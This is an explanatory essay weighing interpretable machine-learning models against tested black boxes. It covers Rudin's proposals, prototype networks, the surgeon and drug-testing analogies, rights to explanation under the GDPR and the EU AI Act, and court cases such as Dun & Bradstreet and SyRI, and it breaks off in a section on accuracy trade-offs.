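Rudin concedes that interpretable models are often harder to build. Constraints such as a limit on the number of terms make the optimisation harder, and experts have to help choose the constraints and the inputs. Many organisations have no analysts trained to build such models. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a team that builds an interpretable model invariably discovers problems in its data, which delays the launch but improves the result.

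She answers that analysts' time and computing cost less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting. Better algorithms have also reduced the work. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical score by hand, adding and removing inputs and rounding the points, before the RiskSLIM algorithm helped him finish. By 2021, the best methods for finding optimal trees could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no inputs within about ten minutes.

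Many teams may never find out how hard it would be for them to build an interpretable model. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) reports that developers still generally prefer post-hoc explanation because they assume an interpretable model would perform worse.

Even where Rudin is right about the total cost, the organisation that pays for the analysts may not suffer from the errors. A bank saves money by skipping the extra work, but a good customer it wrongly refuses bears much of the loss. Rudin makes the same point about companies that sell risk scores to courts. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistake in a score, while the company is unaffected.

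### Keeping a readable model secret

Firms that charge for each prediction could lose their income if the model were simple enough for customers to write on a card. In 2018 Rudin thought only regulation could overcome this obstacle, and she suggested paying developers a lump sum for models that they release to the public. She accepted that a broad ban on black boxes might lead companies to stop doing useful work. She doubted that the risk of people gaming a model justified keeping it secret because, like Molnar, she blamed gaming on the model's design.

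*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) describes a method for giving a refused applicant a true reason for the refusal while revealing little about the rest of the model. The method works on models made of rules, where meeting any one rule is enough for a refusal.

Suppose one rule refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. If the bank tells a 19-year-old applicant this rule, it reveals how the model treats that whole group. The bank instead tells her that the model refuses people who have an income below $5,000 and are 20 or younger. This is true, because everyone who meets both conditions also meets the first. The method chooses the extra conditions so that the explanation e covers as few people in the training data as possible:

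minimise support(e), subject to at most l extra conditions

Here support(e) is the number of training cases that meet every condition in e. A competitor trying to reconstruct the model from its answers then learns less from each explanation. The bank also warns the applicant that there may be other reasons for the refusal.

Zhong and colleagues defend the added condition by pointing out that the bank could have split its rule into one for people aged 20 or younger and one for everyone else, without changing any decision. But the applicant could easily conclude that she should try again at 21, when the model would refuse her again. In 2018 Rudin objected to explanations that mention race when the model does not use it, and much the same objection seems to apply to an explanation that mentions age when the rule ignores it. Outsiders still cannot inspect the whole model for bias, so it also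 remains a black box in the proprietary sense that Rudin and her colleagues used in 2021.

### Prototype networks

Counting terms does not help with photographs, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin instead proposes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of their training images, much as a birdwatcher might point to a sparrow's head and wing bars. According to *The Standard Interpretable Model*, her calls for interpretable designs and evidence that popular post-hoc methods can mislead have drawn more attention to networks built around human concepts.

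The original prototype network, ProtoPNet, came from Rudin's group in 2019. It first passes an image through an ordinary neural network, which produces a grid with a list of numbers at each position. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network finds the grid position most similar to each prototype and adds up the results:

gⱼ = highest similarity between prototype j and any position in the grid

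score for a species = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 0.5 to a prototype of its wing bars. If the weights are 2 and 1, the sparrow's score is 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3. The network chooses the species with the highest score, and a person can see how much each comparison contributed.

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training. The first adjusts the neural network and the prototypes together, so that parts of each image lie close to a prototype of the right species and far from those of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest part of a real training image, so that people can view it. The third adjusts the weights. Rudin reports that the finished networks were about as accurate as the black boxes her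 colleagues derived them from.

Only the network's last steps are readable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* says that a person may not be able to follow how the network turns pixels into numbers, but should be able to check by eye whether it has found the right feature.

That check can be difficult. Elhadri and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on prototype networks and found that a person cannot tell from a match whether colour, shape or texture produced it. In one example, a network gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of bird parts that may look quite different to a person. Training the same design again can produce different prototypes. They also describe the networks' accuracy as uncompetitive, contrary to Rudin's early report. The survey collects problems that researchers mentioned in their papers, so it is a better guide to which problems can occur than to how common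 they are.

Even the picture that accompanies a match can mislead. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the original software enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph. This assumes that each grid position still corresponds to the same place in the image after many layers of processing. The highlighted picture is therefore itself a post-hoc explanation, so Rudin's faithfulness objection applies to it. When *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) combined ProtoPNet with a newer image network, the highlighted areas in two examples fell mostly on the background. Two examples from a paper that proposes a rival design are weak evidence, but they illustrate how the highlighting can fail.

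Prototypes can still help people find faults in a network. Elhadri and colleagues describe a network for skin lesions whose prototypes included coloured patches that appeared only in images of benign lesions. A doctor who saw those prototypes would know that the network was relying on something other than the skin. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) offers a tool for editing prototype-based networks in real time. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), 54 participants examined prototypes for birds, cars or pets, decided whether each one mixed different concepts, and sorted the image parts of those that did. Such corrections can reduce accuracy if people remove a useful feature that does not match their intuition.

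### Language models

Rudin's position on language models has become more qualified. Moshkovitz and colleagues still prefer interpretable models where feasible, but say that many modern systems, including large language models, have no known interpretable design. Post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for those systems.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs claim to have such a design. Their language model has 8 billion adjustable numbers and a layer of human concepts near its output. An automated system first labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, using more than 33,000 concepts. The model's score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions, so a user can see which concepts raised the score and turn a concept up or down.

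Madsen and colleagues report that the model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. They also found that the penalty from adding the concept layer did not grow with model size. These are a company's results on its own product, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training.

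Some of the model's output also comes from a remainder that the named concepts do not cover. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies designs with such a side channel as interpretable, but notes that they give up some fidelity to gain capability.

Even when post-hoc methods are the only option, Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, though not enough to make an explanation useful. Yet when they surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 23.5% had either not checked whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were. A hospital using a language model could therefore be relying on explanations that nobody has tested. Rudin's first proposal would not prevent this, because its ban applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well.

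## The view that tested performance should decide

Rudin's proposed ban does not cover cases where a black box performs better than any interpretable model. In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner known for his work on neural networks, asked people to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of its patients but cannot explain how it works, and a human surgeon who cures 80%. People who think tested performance should decide would choose the AI surgeon, and they would choose a loan model or a diagnostic model the same way.

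### What the surgeon example assumes

If every failed treatment were fatal, 200 of every 1,000 patients would die with the human surgeon and 100 with the machine. A hospital that insisted on the human surgeon would therefore be accepting 100 extra deaths.

The machine's 90% comes from past patients, and it may do worse on new ones. If the human still cures 80%, the choice reverses only when the machine's cure rate falls below 80%, which means that its failures have to more than double. This could happen if the hospital treats patients unlike those in the test. Suppose the machine still cures 90% of familiar patients but only a share r of unfamiliar ones, who make up a share s of the total. Its overall cure rate is

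0.9(1 − s) + rs

which equals 0.8 when s = 0.1/(0.9 − r). If the machine cures half of the unfamiliar patients, they would have to make up 25% of the total before the human became the better choice. If it cures none of them, they would still have to make up 11%.

These figures are reassuring mainly because Hinton chose a lead of ten points. If the human cured 89%, the same calculation would reverse the choice once 2.5% of patients were unfamiliar (0.01/0.4). Real leads are often that small. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on the FICO records, the top three models were within 0.7 points of one another.

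The size of the test matters too. If each cure rate came from 100 patients, the margin of error on the difference would be about ten points either way, and the machine's true lead might be close to zero. With 1,000 patients each, the margin would be about three points. The example therefore strongly supports choosing a black box when its lead is large and well measured, but not when it is only slightly ahead.

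### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London developed this view for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century and are still unsure why it works. London thinks careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation when knowledge of causes is this incomplete.

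He also points out that convincing explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early because these people had more cancer and deaths than the control group. Experts who find a model's reasoning plausible could be wrong in the same way.

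Human judgment is often opaque as well. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an unusual patient relies on associations that her colleagues cannot inspect. Hinton makes a similar point in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, using the example that people can read a handwritten number without being able to explain how. A hospital can at least measure a model's accuracy repeatedly and improve it.

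London concludes that, without firm assurance of offsetting benefits, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" (quoted in Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*). A less accurate model for reading scans misses more cancers or sends more healthy people for needless tests. London does not apply this conclusion to every field. Structural engineers understand the relevant causes well enough to explain why a bridge will stand, and he thinks such explanations help others hold them to account.

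The comparison with drugs sets a high standard for models. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the last stage of trials before approval, fail. A model with a high score on held-out data resembles a drug that has done well in the laboratory. London accepts this, and wants developers to test a model on several datasets, find the conditions in which its accuracy breaks down, and then compare it with usual care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward and record outcomes that matter to them. Regulators would approve it only for the tasks on which it had passed these tests, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Picking the top model from an accuracy table involves very little of this testing.

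In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) add that trust in a drug depends on institutions. People take paracetamol, which nobody fully understands, partly because they trust the trials and the agency behind it. They would not trust an approved drug if they believed the agency had no interest in patients' safety. On this account, a black box needs a credible regulator as well as a good test result.

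London also disputes a well-known example used to argue for interpretable models. Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated people with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which kept their death rate down. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could correct the weight on asthma.

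London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care, a task for which nobody had validated it. This is fair, but a trial of the network as an admissions tool might have exposed the fault only by turning away people with asthma. A doctor who could read the model could object before any patient was at risk.

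### Testing for each goal directly

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues more generally that the word "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. She thinks people often want it for the sake of something else, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision, and that they can pursue those ends in other ways. On her view, people who talk of a "black box problem" usually mistake one possible solution, interpretability, for the problem itself.

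A bank could follow her advice with ordinary tests that don't require anyone to know how the model works. To look for bias, it could compare how often the model wrongly predicted default for women and for men who repaid. To look for error, it could try the model on loans from another region or a later year. To check robustness, it could alter each applicant's account age by a month and count how many decisions change.

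Doshi-Velez and Kim would accept much of this for goals that people can define. They worry about faults that nobody has thought of, which a bank cannot design a test for. A defender of testing can reply that people may also miss such faults when they read a model. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a clinic that decides to treat the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. The White patients may have been sicker, or the clinic's method may have failed to detect illness in Black patients. The clinic can find this gap from outcomes without examining how the model works, although it has to investigate further to learn the cause. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust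 a model they cannot explain if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical justification for how it distributes benefits and harms.

Another of their examples seems to support the case for interpretability. They imagine an algorithm for allocating organs that is simple, transparent and fair, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm need not make people trust it. But anyone who read the algorithm would easily spot the rule, while a test of outcomes would find it only if the data included what the patients drove.

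Other researchers reject a requirement to explain models because they distrust the available explanations. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) warn that post-hoc explanations can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. A doctor who relied on a wrong explanation would be falsely reassured about her patient.

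Hatherley and colleagues give a medical example of the incompleteness Rudin found in saliency maps. A doctor who disagrees with the software's high-risk rating of a breast scan has little reason to change her mind if the software only highlights the parts of the scan that most influenced the rating.

Ghassemi and colleagues caution against making explainability a condition of clinical use and recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead. Internal validation uses held-out patients from the same source as the training data, and external validation uses patients from elsewhere. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a later review, still finds that post-hoc explanations are unstable, have limited fidelity and have had too little clinical validation.

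Rudin makes the same complaint about post-hoc explanations but concludes that hospitals should use models that do not need them. Babic and colleagues also favour linear models and decision trees for critical decisions where such models work, but they doubt that developers can build equally good interpretable models for images, text or detailed health records. According to *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), a substantial proportion of the AI-based devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had already cleared or approved were black boxes.

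### The doctor and the model together

Hinton's surgeon works alone, but many medical models advise a doctor, who is free to ignore them. Hatherley and colleagues therefore argue that the results for patients depend on the doctor and the model together. They accept that the comparison with aspirin is a strong argument against banning black boxes, but say it does not show that doctors are wrong to prefer a model they understand. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. People are more prone to this when they are experts, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find it opaque.

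A less accurate model could lead to more correct decisions if doctors follow it more often. As an invented example, suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, a black box in 90% and an interpretable model in 87%. If doctors follow the black box in 60% of cases and otherwise rely on their own judgment, they are right in 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 = 86% of cases. If they follow the interpretable model in 90% of cases, they are right in 0.9 × 87 + 0.1 × 80 = 86.3%.

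The black box can add ten points to the doctors' accuracy and the interpretable model seven, so doctors would have to follow the interpretable model about 1.43 times as often to gain as much from it. This assumes that they overrule both models at random. If understanding the interpretable model helps them overrule it when it is wrong, a smaller difference in use could be enough.

Some evidence suggests that understanding a model helps the people who use it. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looking for lung lesions reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8% with explainable AI and 79.1% with black-box AI. This result does not settle whether such a gain would make up for a less accurate model.

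Accuracy may also matter less when the doctor makes the final judgment. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some medical practitioners wanted software to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious regions for them to examine. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* would permit a doctor to use a black box when she can confirm its suggestion herself, as a writer can confirm a correction from a spelling checker. She could use it to suggest a diagnosis she had overlooked, which she could check with another test, but not to predict that a patient will die within a year, which she could not check in time.

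Hatherley and colleagues add that even if doctors' preference for interpretable models is a prejudice, designers have reason to respect it, because patients gain nothing from a system that doctors refuse to use. This argument seems weaker, since a convincing trial might change the doctors' minds. Patients may also have different priorities from doctors, as citizens' juries preferred interpretability to accuracy less often in health care than in other areas.

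London could accept much of this reply. The trials he wants measure patients' outcomes, so they would test the doctor and the model together. The remaining dispute is about what a hospital should do before anyone has run such a trial. Hatherley and colleagues think it will often be uncertain which model would help patients more, and they reject a blanket preference for accuracy. Hinton's record is a reason for caution. In 2016 he predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and said there was no need to train new ones. According to The Decoder, he later admitted that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis. He now describes AI as making radiologists more efficient and accurate.

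### Conditions that nobody tested

A test covers only the kinds of patients, equipment and working practices it included. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model will generalise (keep working in new settings).

The test may also measure the wrong outcome. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, points out that institutions often want to predict something they cannot observe directly, such as which patients have severe health needs, so they have to choose a recorded outcome to stand in for it. If the stand-in is less accurate for one group of patients than for another, a model can score well and still serve that group badly, and more testing against the same records would not reveal the problem.

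Defenders of testing answer that hospitals should run broader trials and keep monitoring the model after release. Monitoring can detect a large fault quickly. Suppose the AI surgeon's cure rate drops from 90% to 80%. In the next 100 patients, the hospital should expect about 20 failures instead of 10. If it investigates after 17 or more failures, it will catch the drop about four times in five, with a false alarm only about 2% of the time if the cure rate is still 90%. After those 100 patients, about ten more will have died than the hospital expected.

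A fault that affects few patients is much harder to see. Suppose the cure rate falls to 50% for one patient in twenty and stays at 90% for everyone else. The overall rate is 88%, so the hospital would expect 12 failures per 100 patients instead of 10, a difference that chance could easily hide. After 1,000 patients, the fault will have caused 20 extra deaths. A hospital that counted the affected group separately would see 25 failures among 50 patients instead of the expected 5, but it would have to know which group to count.

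Monitoring also depends on seeing the outcomes. A bank that counts defaults over two years, as in the FICO records, may be slow to discover that a model has gone wrong. And it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Updates cause a further difficulty. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* explains that small changes in the training data, or even in their order, can alter a model in ways that users cannot practically predict. Aspirin is still the same drug after its trial, but developers may have to test a model again after retraining it.

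Some goals of interpretability may not show up in outcome data. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses using AI in decisions to withdraw treatment that doctors consider futile. It suggests that greater accuracy may offset the lack of transparency, but notes that families and hospitals often get into disputes because the reason for stopping treatment is unclear. A family could not learn from even a very accurate prediction whether doctors were stopping treatment because it was hopeless or because the hospital was rationing care.

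## The view that people are owed reasons

Some writers, mostly philosophers and lawyers, think that a bank, court or welfare office owes its reasons to anyone it refuses a loan, parole or a benefit. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan because its black box predicts that she will default. If the bank has tested the black box thoroughly and found it more accurate than any interpretable model, someone who thinks tested performance should decide would require nothing more. These writers would still require the bank to give her its reasons, since an error rate describes the model's performance across all applicants and they think each applicant has her own claim to reasons.

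Whether that claim restricts the bank's choice of model depends on what the reasons are for. People might want reasons so that they can see that a procedure was fair, contest a decision or plan around it, or judge whether the decision had a defensible basis.

### Sharing out scarce resources

Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), mostly oppose a duty to explain medical AI. They would let a neural network detect irregular heartbeats without an explanation, because accuracy matters more there than understanding. But they make an exception when a hospital uses predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets scarce dialysis machines. They want that hospital to use an interpretable model from the start, with procedures and reasons fixed in advance. If the model is less accurate, they call the loss "the price we pay for procedural fairness".

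The two cases seem to differ because patients compete for dialysis machines. A patient with an irregular heartbeat and her doctor both want the right diagnosis. A patient refused dialysis has lost a place to someone else, and she can reasonably ask what rule ranked that person higher. A post-hoc explanation would be a poor answer, since it might cite a factor that played no part in the ranking.

However, other patients do worse under the interpretable model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients each need a machine and only 20 machines are available. The black box gives machines to 18 of the 20 sickest patients and the interpretable model to 17, so the fairer procedure leaves one more very sick patient without treatment. Babic and colleagues do not say how many such patients would be too many. In a later paper, *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* (2023), Babic and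 Cohen argue that it is better to face this kind of loss openly than to rely on post-hoc explanations.

Fazelpour cites the dialysis argument as an example of the common mistake of assuming that a trade-off between two properties of a model must also be a trade-off between two values. The black box's advantage in accuracy may not be real, because recorded kidney damage can be a poor measure of need. If doctors reading the interpretable model noticed and corrected this problem, the hospital's procedure might become both fairer and better at finding the right patients.

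### Contesting a decision and planning ahead

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to rate its teachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Vredenburgh (2021) uses this case in *The Right to Explanation* to argue that institutions owe people explanations.

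Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to something if it protects an important interest that is under threat, if nothing else protects that interest equally well, and if nobody could reasonably reject the burden it imposes. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, adjusting one's conduct to them, and getting mistakes corrected. Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* can do none of these, because nobody tells him the charge or the rules of the court. She limits the right to institutions that have power over people and that people cannot reasonably avoid, and she excludes cases where little is at stake.

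Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that audits protect people well enough. Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh thinks most people with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it. To dispute a test, an applicant needs to know why the employer considers it relevant to the job.

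This shows how evidence can go unused, but a regulator that audited the employers could have found the problem even if no applicant had noticed it. This is a stronger argument against relying on individual complaints than against relying on audits.

Vredenburgh wants institutions to state their general rules and the reasons for them, tell people what usually leads to a good outcome, and provide free experts who can help. She does not ask them to reveal all their workings. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments shows how useful it can be to know a general rule. The system assumed that people earned their annual income evenly over the year. If someone earned $26,000 in six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits for the other six, it would treat her as having earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she earned nothing. The calculation was simple enough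 for anyone to follow, and the problem was a bad assumption that few people knew about. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without learning anything more about how the system had handled their own case.

For more complex systems, Vredenburgh would often let an institution keep the black box and explain it with simpler rules that roughly match its decisions. Rudin objects to this kind of explanation, and Vredenburgh accepts that it can give people an illusion of understanding. Her answer depends on the decision. If the stakes are high and the institution is imposing a harm or distributing something people are entitled to, their right to an explanation rules out opaque procedures that leave them no chance to understand how to comply. Parole seems to belong in this category. If people are competing for a benefit, a rougher explanation may be enough, as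 long as it leaves them all equally well informed.

### Judging whether the reasons are good

An applicant may learn the rule that led to her refusal and still not know whether it is sensible. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, therefore distinguish inscrutable models, which are too complex to follow, from nonintuitive models, whose rules people can follow without seeing why those rules should hold.

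They take an example from a real credit score of around 1980, which awarded points for time at the current address:

| Time at address | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Under 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1½ years to 3 years 5 months | 27 |

Applicants could not get back to 39 points until they had lived at the same address for seven and a half years. Anyone can read this table, but it is hard to say why someone who moved last month should be a safer borrower than someone who moved three years ago. If this score had replaced a black box, applicants would have learned the rule without being given a justification for it.

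Selbst and Barocas think people usually bridge this gap by intuition. Caruana and colleagues relied on it when they distrusted what their pneumonia model had learned about asthma. Intuition works well when a rule is obviously sensible or obviously mistaken. But developers value machine learning partly because it finds true patterns nobody would have guessed, and intuition is little help in judging such patterns.

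Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the alternatives they considered and the constraints they worked under. An interpretable model makes it easier to find the rules that need defending, but it doesn't justify them. Selbst and Barocas ask for more than Rudin does in her proposals, since a developer could publish a short points score and still have no good reason for its points.

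Some writers also think people deserve explanations as a matter of dignity, regardless of how they use them. Selbst and Barocas agree that explanations have inherent value but set this argument aside because it gives little guidance on what kind of explanation people should get or how much accuracy to give up for it.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Selbst and Barocas explain that a lender cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low. A sample form offers 24 standard reasons, such as "length of employment". The lender does not have to tell applicants how or why a factor counted against them, and official guidance suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

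Choosing those reasons can be hard even with a simple score. In an example that Selbst and Barocas take from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, a score adds up points for eight factors and an applicant misses the cutoff by one point. Doing better on any of the eight would have changed the result, so all eight are principal reasons. If the lender lists only four, it can choose any of 70 combinations, and each would be true.

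The Act therefore requires accurate reasons but not an interpretable model, though it may still have influenced which models lenders choose. Selbst and Barocas observed in 2018 that credit models seemed to have stayed fairly simple, and thought the duty to explain refusals was the likely cause. They considered the notices much less useful against discrimination, because an applicant sees only her own result and cannot tell whether the lender refuses one group more often than another.

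Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. It said that trade secrecy protected the rest.

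The court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Dun & Bradstreet could not just send her a complex formula, because that would not be concise or intelligible, and the complexity of its system did not excuse it from explaining. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule protecting trade secrets from such requests was therefore incompatible with EU law.

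The judgment requires an adequate explanation but still lets companies use black boxes. In 2018 Rudin found it unclear whether the GDPR required explanations to be faithful to the model, and the judgment's words "actually applied" suggest that it does. A bank that explains a black box using a second model that approximates it could therefore face legal difficulty if the approximation gives the wrong reason. The bank would run less risk with a model whose workings it could describe directly.

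The GDPR duty applies only to fully automated decisions. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's note *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU reads this broadly, so a credit score counts as a decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. Even so, in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) think the duty would not cover most of the systems that courts use, because these advise judges instead of replacing them.

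Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers such advisory systems if the Act classes them as high-risk. It gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A bank could comply by explaining that a score contributed to a refusal and what else its staff considered, so Article 86 also requires an adequate explanation.

Article 13 comes closer to regulating the model itself, because it requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. A loan officer might be able to do that with a well-documented black box, so the article does not clearly require an interpretable model either. Metikoš and van Domselaar leave open whether courts should use more interpretable systems even if they are somewhat less accurate, and note that the legislation gives little guidance beyond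 the aim of letting people contest decisions.

Article 13 is not yet in force for these systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, such as credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

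Courts have also intervened without relying on a specific duty to explain. In February 2020 the district court of The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system that combined records from several public bodies to flag people for possible benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government kept the model and its risk indicators secret, partly because people might change their behaviour if they knew them. As a result, the court could not check the government's description of how SyRI worked, and people did not automatically learn that it had flagged them. The court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life because it did not make the system transparent and verifiable enough. The court did not require an interpretable model, and even a short decision tree would have had the same problem if the government had kept it secret.

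### Explaining what would have changed the outcome

In the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, the CJEU said that the Austrian court might find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce by rerunning a black box. Write x for the applicant's record and f for the model. The company looks for the nearest record x′ that the model would have approved:

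minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = approve

Here d measures the distance between two records. If such an explanation were always enough, the duty to explain would hardly restrict the choice of model.

The seven-line score that Liu and colleagues learned from the FICO records shows what such an explanation leaves out. The applicant described earlier scored 2 points, with an average account age of 48 months, an external risk estimate of 74 and balances at 30% of her limit. If the bank approved only applicants with 0 points or fewer, raising her average account age to 61 months or her external risk estimate to 79 would qualify her.

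Which change is nearer depends on how the bank compares months with points. It might divide each change by how much that input typically varies among applicants. If account age typically varies by 30 months and the estimate by 10 points, the distances are 13/30 = 0.43 and 5/10 = 0.50, so the bank tells her about account age. If account age varies by only 20 months, its distance is 0.65, and the bank tells her about the estimate instead. Both explanations are true, but neither mentions that her low balances are saving her two points. If she waits 13 months and lets her balances rise to 40% of her limit, the bank will refuse her again.

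Selbst and Barocas think counterfactuals help people who want to change their behaviour, but they mainly object that this approach takes the rules as given and makes the applicant responsible for working around them. They also note that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed these explanations, concede that a person who wants to contest a decision will probably need to understand its logic. To argue that five years is an arbitrary cutoff for account age, for instance, the applicant would need to know the cutoff and the bank's reasons for it.

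A counterfactual therefore seems sufficient for a small and reversible decision, such as refusing someone a €10 phone contract. It is a weaker answer to someone who has lost a benefit and believes the rule itself is unfair. If the bank used a points score, it could give her the whole table and let her work out every counterfactual herself.

### Opaque officials and people who game the rules

London's point that human judgment is often opaque applies to officials as much as to doctors. A loan officer may not know why she distrusted an applicant, and the reasons she writes down may not be the ones that led to her decision. It can therefore seem unfair to require more transparency from a model than from a person.

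Vredenburgh agrees that bureaucracies are often opaque, so she applies the right to them too. The law already requires many officials to give reasons. Judges in Europe must give reasoned judgments, for example, and UK employers must give reasons for a dismissal if the worker asks. In her view, people need to know the rule and why it was appropriate to apply it, but seldom what went through an official's mind.

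When people suspect hidden motives, patterns of decisions can be more revealing. US regulators treat it as a sign of discrimination if an employer's hiring rate for one group is less than 80% of its rate for the group with the highest rate. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 38% of female applicants has a ratio of 76%, and may have to justify its hiring procedure. A regulator could apply the same test to a black box, so this reply gives some support to judging models by their results.

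Vredenburgh still thinks that algorithms should meet requirements at least as strict as those for people, and perhaps stricter, because software can now produce explanations easily. This would be convincing if those explanations were reliable. If Rudin is right that they often are not, an institution that wants reliable explanations has to accept the drawbacks of an interpretable model or settle for approximate reasons.

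Reasons can also help people game a system. Molnar would keep proxies out of the model, while Vredenburgh would tell people what causes good outcomes, so that they work on those instead of the proxies. But an institution has to know the causes before it can give this advice, and a model trained only to predict defaults does not show what makes people repay.

The approach is also of little help in fraud detection, where the people most interested in the rules may want to avoid getting caught. The CJEU's treatment of trade secrets may be a better guide there. An agency could show the full model to a court or regulator and give each person it flags enough detail to respond to the suspicion.

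Some philosophers reject the claim. *No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming paper, argues that people usually have no right to most kinds of explanation, including an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. Vredenburgh herself thinks that explanations are sometimes too burdensome or the wrong remedy. Someone who learns why she lost a benefit gains little if she has no way to appeal. If banks used a variety of credit models, a refusal by one bank would matter less, and so would a detailed explanation of it.

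## Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Requiring interpretable models is easy to defend if they predict as well as black boxes, but harder if they lead to more mistakes about people. Many researchers assume they do. A chart from a presentation by DARPA, the US military's research agency, depicts explainability falling as performance rises. Rudin thinks this is wrong for most tabular data. Real cases support both views, because the difference in accuracy depends on how much data a team has, how predictable the outcome is, and whether the input is a table or something like text.

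### How a restriction can raise or lower error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, sidestep the argument over what interpretability means. They assume that someone has already judged which models are interpretable, and ask what happens when a developer may choose only from those. In their analysis, a trained model's error on new cases has two parts:

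error = lowest error of any model in the class + extra error from choosing with limited data

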